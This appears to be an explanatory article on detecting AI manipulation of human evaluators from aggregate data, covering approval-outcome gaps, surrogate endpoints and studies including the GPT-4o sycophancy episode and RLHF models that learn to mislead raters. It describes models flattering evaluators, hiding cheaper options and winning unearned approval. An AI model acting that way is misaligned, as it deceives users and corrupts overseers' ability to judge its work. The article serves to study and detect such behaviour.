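# Detecting AI manipulation of human evaluators from patterns across many interactions

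## What can many interactions show that one cannot?

Developers of AI systems rely on evaluators, or raters, who are people whose judgments of a system's output are used to train, select or oversee that system. Some are paid annotators who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Some are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or vote on Arena, a public site that ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models. Others are specialists who check a model's code or analysis before anyone acts on it. An AI system that does this job is called an AI judge, and findings about AI judges do not necessarily hold for people.

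These verdicts directly shape systems trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers adjust a model to produce more of what evaluators favoured and less of what they marked down. This raises approval, meaning the evaluator's favourable verdict at the time of judging. Developers usually want a good outcome, where an outcome is a later or independent measure of whether the output was good, such as a verified answer or a result in the user's life. Outputs that win approval mostly have good outcomes too, but some may not. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system trained on human feedback could raise its score through manipulation. If flattery makes evaluators a little more generous, training strengthens the flattery, even if no developer intended it.

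Manipulation is influence that changes a person's judgment by means other than relevant reasons and evidence, and that the person does not recognise as such. Suppose an evaluator is checking a model's reading of a contract. The model can inform her by pointing to the relevant clause, or persuade her openly by arguing that the clause supports its reading. It can also try to manipulate her by remarking that experienced reviewers usually see this at once, which adds nothing about the contract but makes disagreement slightly embarrassing. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception as a type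 of manipulation, and distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are laid out.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledges that "hidden influence" is the most influential definition of manipulation but raises the guilt trip as a counterexample, since a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. Hidden manipulation is the harder problem for AI oversight, because a rater who notices a guilt trip can report it.

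### Why one transcript settles so little

The remark about experienced reviewers might be true, or it might be filler or clumsy politeness. Almost any single reply has an innocent explanation, and a model that shifts verdicts only slightly never has to write a reply without one.

Even trained readers with a detailed scoring scheme struggle to judge manipulation from a single conversation. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a hidden objective and had each hold four-turn conversations with a simulated user, played by another model. An AI judge then scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, from fabricated facts to emotional blackmail. Fourteen human annotators, working in pairs, scored 1,680 of the dialogues under the same scheme. The raw totals were hard to compare because the AI judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some annotators'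 ran from 0 to 120, and even partners reading the same dialogues had different scoring habits. Yue and colleagues therefore rescaled each scorer's results to a common mean and spread. After rescaling, the correlation between the AI judge's scores and the humans' was 0.459.

They take the correlation of 0.459 as support for the AI judge's reliability, which seems generous. The association is certainly not due to chance, but the AI judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones (0.459 squared is 0.21). The readers also had help, because the scheme let them consult the model's private reasoning as well as its replies, while an evaluator in ordinary work would usually have only the replies.

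Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to build software that would label a chatbot's manipulative tactics from the text of the conversation alone, but gave up. Two of them first labelled 100 replies independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. An AI classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, close to chance. For their experiment, they instead had the manipulative chatbot choose and record its tactic before writing each reply, which works only when the experimenter controls the manipulator.

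Blatant cases are easier to identify. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), two coders checked 150 chatbot turns for "dark patterns", conversational moves that exploit mental shortcuts to steer the user. Their kappa for agreement on whether a turn contained one was 0.78. However, the experimenters had instructed the chatbot to produce five specific patterns, for example by claiming outright to remember the smell of the bread in Paris, and the coders used a codebook that defined those five. This probably explains most of the difference from the DISARM result. A codebook helps much less in detecting kinds of influence that nobody has described yet.

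The coders were also outside the conversation. An evaluator is inside it, and the influence alters the judgment she would use to detect it. The main experiment in *AI Watchdog* shows how little people in that position notice. Its 150 participants, all ordinary users rather than raters, planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten scripted dark patterns. A control group got no help spotting them. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Two other groups saw a warning whenever a monitoring program detected a pattern. One of these had to type a response before continuing, while the other could dismiss the warning.

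Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured separately whether participants noticed manipulation and whether they resisted it. Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 120 of the 150 flagged nothing, and the median was zero in every group. To measure resistance, the researchers counted how often participants took the option the chatbot was pushing. The control group took it 71.7% of the time, and the group with dismissable warnings took it 53.7% of the time. This was the only statistically reliable improvement, but that group neither flagged significantly more messages nor reported more awareness of manipulation afterwards. Flattery was the most extreme case across all groups, with participants flagging 4% of the flattering turns and following the chatbot's suggestion after 77% of them.

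With thirty people in each group, the failure to find a difference in noticing rules out only large effects. Every group also received the same steering, so the 71.7% includes an unknown number of people who would have liked the suggestion anyway. Still, the result is a problem for any scheme that waits for evaluators to complain, because we would expect no complaints about either an honest model or a skillfully manipulative one.

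Because some people would have liked the suggestion anyway, even careful reading can't establish that a reply distorted a verdict. That claim means the verdict would have been different without the reply, and nobody has a record of that other verdict. Comparing the evaluator's views before and after the conversation doesn't solve the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues explain, people change their minds without being manipulated, and many of the changes are for the better. An evaluator who has just learned what a contract clause means, for example, ought to judge differently. The baseline has to be how her view would have changed anyway, which can't be observed for one person on one occasion.

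Even a perfect list of suspicious phrases would not be enough, because counting manipulative cues in transcripts measures what a model tried and is a poor guide to whether it changed anyone's judgment. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 10,101 members of the public discussed policy, investments or health supplements with a model that was secretly advocating one side. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, an AI judge found such tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy. When they gave it the same covert goal without that instruction, the share was 8.8%. On most of the policy measures, both versions influenced people more than static information cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions, even though one used manipulative tactics in over three times as many replies.

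### What averaging recovers

In *AI Watchdog*, a chatbot praised a hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the group that saw dismissable warnings. The chatbot's influence is visible only by comparing groups, because any single booking could come from someone who had their own reasons for choosing the more expensive hotel.

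The same holds for much smaller effects, provided there are enough verdicts. Imagine that evaluators approve 70% of a model's outputs and that some change in the model pushes this to 72%. An evaluator who gives fifty verdicts a day now approves, on average, one more output a day, which neither she nor her supervisor could pick out from ordinary variation. Any one verdict is still just a yes or a no. But the random ups and downs of individual verdicts partly cancel in an average, and the shift does not. If *n* verdicts come from before the change and *n* from after it, and the verdicts are independent of one another, the typical chance difference between the two approval rates is

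√(0.70 × 0.30 / *n* + 0.72 × 0.28 / *n*).

With 100 verdicts on each side this is about 6.4 percentage points, and a two-point shift disappears in it. With 10,000 on each side it is about 0.64 points, so the shift is three times the size of the noise. (Real verdicts are not independent, because each rater contributes many, and a proper sample-size calculation has to allow for that.)

Averages can also reveal how common something is without revealing where it is. The best-known demonstration dates from 2024 and concerns AI-written text, not manipulation. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, wanted to know how much of the peer review at AI conferences came from ChatGPT, at a time when people could barely tell such text from human writing and software detectors were unreliable. They did not try to classify reviews. They treated the whole collection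 as a mixture,

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*,

where *P* describes how human reviewers write, *Q* describes how the AI model writes, and α is the unknown AI share. For *P* they used reviews from before ChatGPT's release. For *Q* they had a model write reviews of papers under the same instructions that human reviewers receive. They reduced each sentence to the adjectives it contained, and then looked for the value of α that made the observed collection most probable.

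Suppose an adjective occurs in 1 of every 100 human sentences and 11 of every 100 AI sentences, and that it occurs in 2 of every 100 sentences in a new batch of reviews. A mixture with one AI sentence in ten would produce exactly that rate. The adjective doesn't show that a machine wrote any particular sentence, because humans use the word too. But combining many adjectives across thousands of reviews makes the estimate of the AI share fairly precise. The shifts in real reviews were large. For example, the probability of "meticulous" appearing in a sentence rose 34.7-fold in the 2024 reviews for ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

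Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with known shares of AI text, and its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. They estimated that AI accounted for 6.5% to 16.9% of the peer-review text at four conferences after ChatGPT's release. For ICLR, the estimate rose from 1.6% before the release to 10.6% after it. The
true share before the release should have been about zero, so the 1.6% roughly indicates the method's error. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise. The method was also more accurate than classifying texts one at a time and counting the results. The best detector they tried for that was off by as much as 6.2 points on familiar material and 11.2 on unfamiliar material.

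The principle carries over to manipulated verdicts, but the estimator mostly does not. Liang and colleagues could produce as much known AI text as they liked, but nobody has a comparable set of verdicts known to be manipulated, so there is no *Q*. A counterpart to *P* is easier to get, from verdicts given before the model arrived or by evaluators who have never worked with it. With only this baseline, a monitor can detect that verdicts have shifted but cannot estimate what share of them is corrupt.

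Coordinated influence on public opinion raises a similar problem. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which AI agents' individual messages looked organic, but adding 80 agents opposed to a position raised the share against it by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism. The simulations included no evaluators, and the effects were far larger than a cautious model would need in order to manipulate them.

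Three changes in evaluators are worth tracking across many interactions. An approval-outcome gap is a rise in approval that changes in outcomes don't explain. Convergence is when evaluators' beliefs or verdicts become more alike over time. Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater scores items of the same quality.

### Change, cause and manipulation

Suppose the approval rate has risen from 70% to 72% since a model update, with enough verdicts to rule out chance. Concluding from this that the model is manipulating its raters involves three separate claims, which need different evidence.

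Averaging across many interactions supports the claim that something changed. This claim is the easiest to establish, and a very large sample makes it almost too easy, because even trivial shifts stand out.

A change in evaluators' behavior does not prove that the model caused it, because the developer may have hired new raters, rewritten the guidelines or sent easier tasks in the same month. More data does not help, since averaging removes random noise but not systematic differences. The peer-review estimates have the same weakness, and Liang and colleagues list changes in topics and reviewers over time as a source of error. A comparison does help, ideally between evaluators assigned at random to the new model or the old one. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to the chatbot or to the information cards, so they can say with some confidence that talking to the model caused the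 difference.

The researchers still cannot say that manipulation caused the change. They explain that their measure, "persuasive efficacy", records whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, which good arguments can bring about as well as tricks. This caution is warranted, since earlier experiments that they review traced much of AI models' persuasive power to the facts in their replies. With raters, an even simpler innocent explanation is that the updated model gives better answers and deserves the extra two points. Showing that the model manipulated raters, and not only that it caused the increase, requires evidence that the outputs did not improve enough to earn the approval, and that relevant reasons and evidence do not explain the rest.

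Approval rates may not show whether a model intended to manipulate its raters. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. A model that picked up flattery as a habit in training could produce the same approval rates as one that works out which rater to flatter.

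## How is a gap between approval and outcomes measured?

An approval rate could rise after a model update because the answers improved, the evaluators became more generous, or the mistakes became more convincing. To distinguish these causes and measure the gap between approval and outcomes, researchers need an outcome for each answer as well as the evaluator's verdict. They can then calculate the false approval rate, which is the share of bad outputs that evaluators approve. This rate is more informative than average approval because it shows whether the extra approval went to bad outputs.

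### Three ways to reach 78%

Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 answers before an update and 1,000 after it, and someone later checks every answer against a trusted key. Each batch contains 600 correct answers. Before the update, evaluators approve 540 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, an approval rate of 70%. After it, they approve 540 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, a rate of 78%. All the extra approvals went to wrong answers, and the false approval rate rose from 40% to 60%. Anyone who relies on approved answers is now worse off, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

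The same 78% could also come from evaluators who have become more lenient about everything, or from a more accurate model whose evaluators have not changed.

| | Correct answers | Correct and approved | Wrong but approved | Approval | False approval rate | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 600 | 540 | 160 | 70% | 40% | 77% |
| Wrong answers more convincing | 600 | 540 | 240 | 78% | 60% | 69% |
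| Evaluators more lenient | 600 | 588 | 192 | 78% | 48% | 75% |
| Model more accurate | 760 | 684 | 96 | 78% | 40% | 88% |

A little algebra turns this into a measure of the gap. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and *f* the false approval rate. Then

approval = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

If evaluators still approve correct answers at rate *t* and incorrect ones at rate *f*, a change in accuracy changes approval by (*t* − *f*) times as much. Here *t* − *f* is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so accuracy would have to rise by 16 points to account for an eight-point rise in approval. If accuracy had risen by only four points, it would account for two of the eight, leaving a gap of six.

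In the lenient row, evaluators approve eight points more of both the correct and the wrong answers, but leniency can also raise approval of wrong answers more. Suppose evaluators approve any answer that looks convincing enough, and then lower that threshold. Most correct answers had already passed, so the newly approved ones are disproportionately wrong. If how convincing the correct and wrong answers look follows bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until approval reaches 78% lets through about 568 correct answers and 212 wrong ones, for a false approval rate of 53%. A higher false approval rate can therefore result from leniency alone. It is more suspicious when approval of correct answers stays the same, as in the second row, because evaluators have then become worse at telling right from wrong.

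Even that pattern can arise without manipulation, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose 200 of the original 400 wrong answers contained blatant errors, and evaluators approved 20% of them. The other 200 contained subtle errors, and evaluators approved 60%. An update that fixed every blatant error would raise the false approval rate from 40% to 60% without making any answer more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reduced this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong. They also hid from evaluators which version had written an answer, and showed each evaluator a question only once so that nobody improved by seeing it again. Restricting the questions doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a program counts as wrong whether it fails one test or all of them.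 An update can still replace blatant errors with subtle ones on the same question.

The calculation also needs outcomes for answers that evaluators rejected. A team that audits only approved answers can work out the last column of the table, but not the false approval rate.

### Innocent explanations and how to check them

Better style can raise approval more than accuracy without any manipulation. A clear layout helps evaluators recognise a correct answer, and readers may value it even if accuracy stays the same, in which case the answer key is too narrow a measure of quality. But style can also help wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. A developer can test whether style caused the extra approval by rewriting the old and new answers in the same plain style, keeping their content, and giving them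 to evaluators who have seen neither. If the extra approval disappears, style was responsible, and the false approval rate in the original data shows whether it made the answers easier or harder to judge.

Flaws in the outcome measure can distort the measured gap. If 98% of answers already pass a check, the pass rate can rise by at most two points, while approval can still rise by more. Harder test questions solve this. Random errors in the answer key are another problem, because they do not simply cancel out. In the last row of the table, the model really did improve. If one label in ten were wrong at random, the measured gain in accuracy would shrink from 16 points to 12.8, and the measured difference between *t* and *f* would shrink from 50 points to 39. The formula would then attribute only five points of the eight-point rise in approval to the improvement, and the other three would look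 like a gap. Carefully relabelling a sample gives an estimate of the error rate, which allows a correction.

Benefits may also arrive after the study has ended. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that often have important longer-term effects. Across 24 trials, the drugs' effect on tumour shrinkage correlated only modestly with their effect on survival (0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89). Similarly, if an AI tutor's lessons improve students' results only next term, its popularity this term would look undeserved. Researchers can check for this by measuring outcomes for the same people at several later dates. If the gap between approval and outcomes closes, that suggests the benefits were delayed, while a widening gap suggests harm that evaluators could not foresee.

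Overall approval can change because different people are judging, or because they are judging different things, even if everyone's standards stay the same. Suppose half of a model's ratings come from users who approve 80% of answers and half from users who approve 60%, although both groups receive equally accurate answers. If the first group's share of ratings grows to 90%, overall approval rises from 70% to 78%. Comparing each group's approval rate before and after the change reveals this, as does recalculating the new overall rate with the old proportions. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model, where possible, avoids the problem.

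People may rate a model higher because it is new. This effect should fade as each person gains experience with the model, so the developer should plot approval against time since first use rather than calendar date. The developer should also follow the same people throughout, because otherwise average approval will rise as disappointed users leave. Fading approval does not completely rule out manipulation, because evaluators might also learn to recognize flattery.

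### Approval as a surrogate endpoint

Medical trials have long used surrogate endpoints as quick substitutes for direct measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Approval similarly appeals to AI developers because it is available immediately, while a good outcome measure is often slow or expensive.

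Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that a surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome it replaces. They cite criteria from the statistician Ross Prentice, which essentially require the surrogate to also capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome. Approval usually correlates with outcomes, because evaluators approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. To meet the other requirement, approval would have to reflect the whole net effect of a model update on outcomes, so an update that only made the model's tone more confident would have to leave approval unchanged.

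The heart drugs encainide and flecainide show how badly the second requirement can fail. Patients with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat had almost four times the usual risk of cardiac death, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States took these two drugs or a third, similar one. When a trial later compared encainide and flecainide with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack, 63 patients on the drugs died, against 26 on the placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes this pattern as the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

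Fleming and DeMets explain such failures by how a treatment, a surrogate and an outcome are causally connected. A surrogate can fail because it is not on the causal path to the outcome. This is normally true of approval of factual answers, since a thumbs-up doesn't make an answer correct. Approval is more like a symptom of quality, and a model can produce the symptom without the quality. A treatment can also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a chatbot might please a user by leaving out an unwelcome warning, and the omission might later harm him.

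Surrogates sometimes work, but showing that one does takes many trials that measure a treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the outcome. Blood pressure has that support. An example in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure brought proportionally larger reductions in cardiovascular disease and death. Without such support, relying on a surrogate is more likely to overstate a treatment's benefit than to understate it. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main result overestimate health benefits by more than 40%.

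DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class. For example, Fleming and DeMets review an analysis of 50 trials in which treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and coronary deaths by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

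A model update is probably the AI counterpart of a drug trial. A developer could measure how each past update changed approval and outcomes, then check whether the changes in approval predict the changes in outcomes. Even if they do, that would give limited reassurance about a model trained much harder on approval, because that training may change how the model gets approval.

### Ratings that point away from later results

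Students who rate their professors are much like evaluators, because they judge the teaching before they know how useful it will be. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this with records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to professors at random, so strong students could not seek out particular teachers. All sections of introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. Professors divided the marking by question, so they had little room to raise their own students' scores through lenient marking. Students then had to take further mathematics, science and engineering courses that built on calculus.

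Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's "value added", the professor's contribution to students' results, separately for the calculus course and for later courses. They compared both estimates with the professor's average student ratings. Professors whom students rated highly for helping them learn tended to raise calculus scores (a rank correlation of 0.36) but to lower scores in the later courses (−0.31). All six rating questions they report showed the same reversal, although three of the negative associations were significant only at the looser 10% level. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student ratings.

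These effects are small and less certain than the correlations suggest. A professor one standard deviation better than average changed students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation. The covariance between a professor's two kinds of value added was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their 2008 working paper, Carrell and West concluded only that, across all subjects, ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than that higher ratings predict lower achievement.

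This is not evidence of manipulation either. Carrell and West suggest that inexperienced professors may teach closely to the exam while experienced ones teach more broadly, but say they can only speculate about the mechanism. The most useful lesson for AI monitoring is that even an objective, fairly marked exam common to all students can fail to reveal a conflict between ratings and outcomes. The calculus exam mostly agreed with the ratings, and the conflict appeared only in later courses, so a monitor that trusted the exam as its outcome measure would have found little wrong.

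### Asking again in hindsight

Evaluators can also give a second rating once they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI shopping assistants. In a typical scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and must choose among three whose features only the assistant can see. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation rewards the assistant for claiming that a television has 8K resolution, whether or not it does.

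The researchers scored each choice by its "true utility" to the customer. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

One study trained assistants on feedback from an AI judge that played the customer. When the judge rated the assistant right after the conversation, the trained assistant's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its utility fell to −0.71. When the judge saw a simulated result of the purchase before rating, the trained assistant's average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its utility was positive, at 0.18.

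Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to play the customer and randomly assigned each to an assistant trained in one of these two ways. Participants rated the assistant immediately after their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Result with human participants | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
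|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants looked equally good on immediate ratings alone. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. The participants were members of the public, not working evaluators, doing a short shopping exercise with an unusually clear standard for success. The human results show that immediate ratings did not reflect a large difference in outcomes. They cannot show that training raised those ratings, because the participants never used an untrained assistant.

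The method simulates consequences because real ones often arrive too late to use in training. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because it doesn't take the conversation as input, so nothing the assistant says can make the simulated result look better. When Liang and colleagues simulated results with the assistant's own smaller model instead of a large one, utility was still positive, at 0.12. A monitor would need more accuracy than this, since random errors in the outcomes can produce an apparent gap even when there is none.

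Hindsight feedback also covers only what the evaluator sees. In one simulated case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended a suitable one at $950 and said it was the only one that qualified, although another qualifying model cost $770. The customer would have discovered that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper dishwasher had them too.

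### When there is no trusted outcome

Evaluators often judge work that has no answer key, such as strategic advice or a long research summary. A developer may still be able to establish trusted outcomes for a small sample. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge answers to reading questions, whereas panels of three to five people had settled the correct answers with no time limit. A developer could likewise give independent experts the original sources and plenty of time to judge a random sample of both approved and rejected outputs. The experts should reach their own conclusions before reading the model's argument. If they start from the same persuasive text, they may make the same mistake as the evaluators, and agreement between the two groups would hide it.

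A developer can also plant mistakes in work that experts have verified and count how often evaluators approve the result. This directly measures the false approval rate for the planted mistakes, but they may be easier to spot than the ones that survive training on human approval.

Later events, such as a customer returning a product or an engineer undoing a code change, can also serve as rough outcomes. These events are themselves surrogates, and are worth grading as surrogates are in medicine. The glossary of OMERACT, an organisation concerned with outcome measures in rheumatology, reproduces a US regulatory definition that divides surrogate endpoints into validated, "reasonably likely" and candidate ones. Most records of such events in AI would start as candidates, and training a model to improve one of them would make that record even less trustworthy.

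For a poem or a choice of wallpaper, the outcome may simply be the evaluator's considered preference. A second rating some weeks later can still reveal regret. If a second rating is impossible, a monitor can report that approval rose and compare evaluators, but it has no basis for saying the increase was undeserved.

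## Has approval been seen to rise without better outcomes?

Since 2024, AI developers and researchers have reported five cases that look like approval rising without better outcomes. Four concern ordinary users, whose ratings sometimes feed back into training. Only Wen and colleagues ran an experiment in which people worked as evaluators and had their verdicts checked against an answer key. Critics have since found serious faults in how the team trained its models.

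### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

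OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, each of which scores responses for a quality the company wants, such as correctness or safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

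Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company went with the users' reaction and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

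OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests and no outcomes for users, so nobody outside the company knows how much approval rose or how users fared. The claim that the update was worse is probably right, but it rests on the company's own judgment of the model's behaviour, not on a measurement. The cause is also uncertain, because an A/B test can show that an update as a whole made users more approving, but this update bundled several changes. Training the same update without the thumbs signal would have shown how much that signal mattered, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

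The episode is also a partial exception to the rule that reading individual conversations is rarely conclusive. Testers who chatted with the model noticed something wrong, even though the aggregate figures looked good. They probably noticed because the sycophancy was blatant. They might have missed it in a model that raised approval by only two percentage points.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let some users try certain models early and give feedback. Most of these changes give the company evidence other than approval, which is the right kind of fix because the A/B tests had measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had little to compare those results with.

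### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They had an AI classifier rate each conversation, from "none" to "severe", for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A model could distort a user's beliefs by confirming his suspicion of a government plot. It could distort his value judgments if he relies on it to tell him who is in the right in his relationships, and his actions if it writes his break-up message and he sends it unchanged.

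The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In its own summary of the research, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These rates depend on the classifier. Sharma and colleagues checked it against human labels and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all except those that humans rated severe.

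To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also held across topics, so it does not just reflect people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

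The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings were above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted or made value judgments in ways they seemed to regret. The second result resembles that of the shopping experiment, in which customers lowered their ratings after learning what they had really bought. The pattern suggests that people withdraw approval when they discover a bad outcome, and that someone with a false belief may never discover that it is false.

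Part of this contrast, however, comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They had no independent record of outcomes, so they relied on what users typed. They took remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition" as a sign of a regretted action, and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They took "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of a false belief, but a satisfied user would also write that. This problem also affects the higher ratings for mere potential, though less. For example, telling the model "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts towards a severe rating, and a user who says so presumably likes the model already.

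The users also chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The finding is therefore a correlation between approval and the risk of bad outcomes.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, although it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations:

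- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time the increase began. But the rise took several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump.
- Users talked more about high-risk topics such as relationships. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share also rose within those topics.
- Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.
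- Better models may have led to fewer complaints about basic mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have the potential to distort and another 400 are complaints about mistakes. If the complaints fall by half, the same 50 conversations are now among 800, and their share rises from 5% to 6.25%.

The researchers could not separate these explanations and think several probably contributed. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which, if true, makes more flattering models a less likely cause. The trend is in how common these conversations are, so it does not show that approval rose.

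Higher ratings would matter more if training on them taught models to distort answers. Developers often use human feedback to build a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. Its scores then serve as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit distorted answers, for instance by asking an assistant to validate a doubtful claim. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets of them. The share of distorting responses among those picked barely rose or fell as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured them.

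This result weakens the case that training on users' approval automatically teaches models to distort, at least when the ratings affect training through a preference model. However, the preference model did little to discourage distorting responses either. The AI grader that labelled the responses was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. The result is weaker evidence about systems trained more directly on users' ratings, as the GPT-4o update partly was.

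Flattery can manipulate even someone who invites it, if she mistakes it for evidence. A user who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her learns nothing about them from the reply "CONFIRMED", but the reply may well make her more certain. Anthropic says that users in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts and scripts they receive. The researchers found no sign of Claude pushing people towards a goal of its own, but that does not rule out manipulation through flattery.

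### Advice followed, well-being unchanged

Transcripts rarely show what happened to people afterwards, but researchers running a trial can ask them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants in eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while those in the ninth, a control group, talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

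By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most serious problems still reported following the advice. The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and similar matters into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than the hobby group, but at the follow-up there was no detectable difference.

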